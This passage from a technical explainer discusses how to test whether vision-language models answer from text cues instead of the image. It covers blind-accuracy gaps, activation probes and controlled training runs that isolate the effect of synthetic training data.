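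The real questions may also be harder. A comparison model that never trained on the synthetic data can help check this. If it loses as much accuracy as the developer's model, the drop is probably due to difficulty. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their study of examples in the prompt. Their contradicting images had to be synthetic, so they generated the normal ones too, to keep the two groups from differing in source.

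The subjects need matching because a difference in content can be mistaken for a difference in appearance. For example, much of the ImageNet gap between Hammoud and colleagues' real and synthetic pairs came from content.

A good score on photographs doesn't show that a model uses the images, because most photographs agree with common knowledge and the model can answer many questions about them from the text. The developer should also run the real-image test without the images and report the difference between the two scores, called the vision-blind gap.

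### Looking for the behaviour inside the model

All of these tests compare outputs. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of text reliance in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers.

To label the training examples, they ran each question with and without its image. If the answer was the same and the two responses used similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out most other cases as ambiguous.

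A probe could score well just by recognising the topic of the question. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where some versions produced a mirage-like response and others didn't. Pairing one version of each kind gives two examples with the same image and meaning. These pairs also show that a small change in wording can alter whether a model answers without its image.

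The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the models' main layer outputs, were right 57% to 75% of the time on balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%. A classifier that saw only the response text scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but by as little as 1.3 points.

Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%. The labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image, which makes these results less surprising.

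Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirage-like responses have two causes. In some cases the model answers from the text alone, and in others it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They describe their evidence as correlational. If they are right, removing text cues from the training data would fix only the responses that come from the text alone.

The labels are also uncertain. A model may give the same answer with and without an X-ray because it ignored the X-ray, or because the X-ray confirmed what the question suggested. A probe trained on such labels can't distinguish these cases. For now, probes are better for choosing which responses to examine than for deciding whether a model passes.

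### Finding out whether the synthetic data are to blame

A model can fail every one of these tests for reasons unrelated to its synthetic data. The language model may have learned the expectation from ordinary text, the image encoder may miss small details, or the test may contain its own cues. Asadi and colleagues similarly say that their own explanation, that models learn to ignore images during joint training, still needs controlled training experiments.

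The most direct experiment trains the same model twice and changes only the source of one part of the data. To study generated questions, for example, one run could use questions written by people and the other could use questions that a generator wrote about the same images. Both runs need:

- the same starting model and training settings
- the same number of examples, with answers of similar length and accuracy
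- the same mix of question types, unless that mix is what the developer wants to study
- several repeats with different random seeds, to show how much results vary by chance

The developer tests the starting model and both trained models on held-out generated questions, with and without the images. A second test uses real photographs and questions from people who wrote none of the training data. If the people who wrote the first run's questions also wrote this test, that run would have an unfair advantage.

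Suppose the results, in per cent, are:

| Measure | Trained on human questions | Trained on generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blind accuracy, generated test | 40 | 52 |
| Accuracy with the image, generated test | 62 | 66 |
| Vision-blind gap (points) | 22 | 14 |
| Accuracy with the image, real-image test | 60 | 55 |

The generated questions raised accuracy on the generated test, but they raised blind accuracy three times as much, and the model did worse on the real-image test. This is strong evidence that the model learned a shortcut from the generated questions. If blind accuracy and the real-image score had both risen, the model would more likely have learned useful knowledge from the questions. If the blind scores and the gap had matched but the real-image score had fallen, distribution shift would be the better explanation.

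Small differences between scores may be noise. With 2,000 test questions and accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points, and variation across random seeds adds to the uncertainty.

This comparison can trace the problem to the source of the questions but not to a particular cue, because human and generated questions differ in many ways. A third run can test one suspected cue by repairing it and leaving the rest of the generated data unchanged. If the vision-blind gap and the real-image score recover, the cue was probably responsible.

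#### Which studies come close

Goyal and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced training data of the same size. People wrote all of the questions, so the study shows the effect of balance but not the effect of using a generator.

Brown and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 template questions shows what the model learned from the questions, but it did not include a matching run with questions from another source. Kulgod and colleagues at Zoox changed only the distractors, which is close to the ideal third run, but they tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on.

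The Recap-DataComp-1B experiment varied the share of synthetic captions while keeping the images the same, and Hammoud and colleagues replaced the captions and the images of CC3M separately. Both tested their encoders on real photographs. Neither measured blind accuracy, which has no direct equivalent for an encoder that matches images with captions, so these studies can show a loss of performance but not that a text shortcut caused it.

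Other controlled experiments change the training method. Luo and colleagues compared two training objectives on data from the same pipeline, and Ahmed and colleagues tested which parts of their method reduced mirages. These comparisons help researchers choose a remedy but can't show whether synthetic data caused the original failure.

The Zoox experiment would need the least work to complete. Both models would still have to be tested on both sets of distractors, and on questions written by people to see whether the repair also helps outside the synthetic data.
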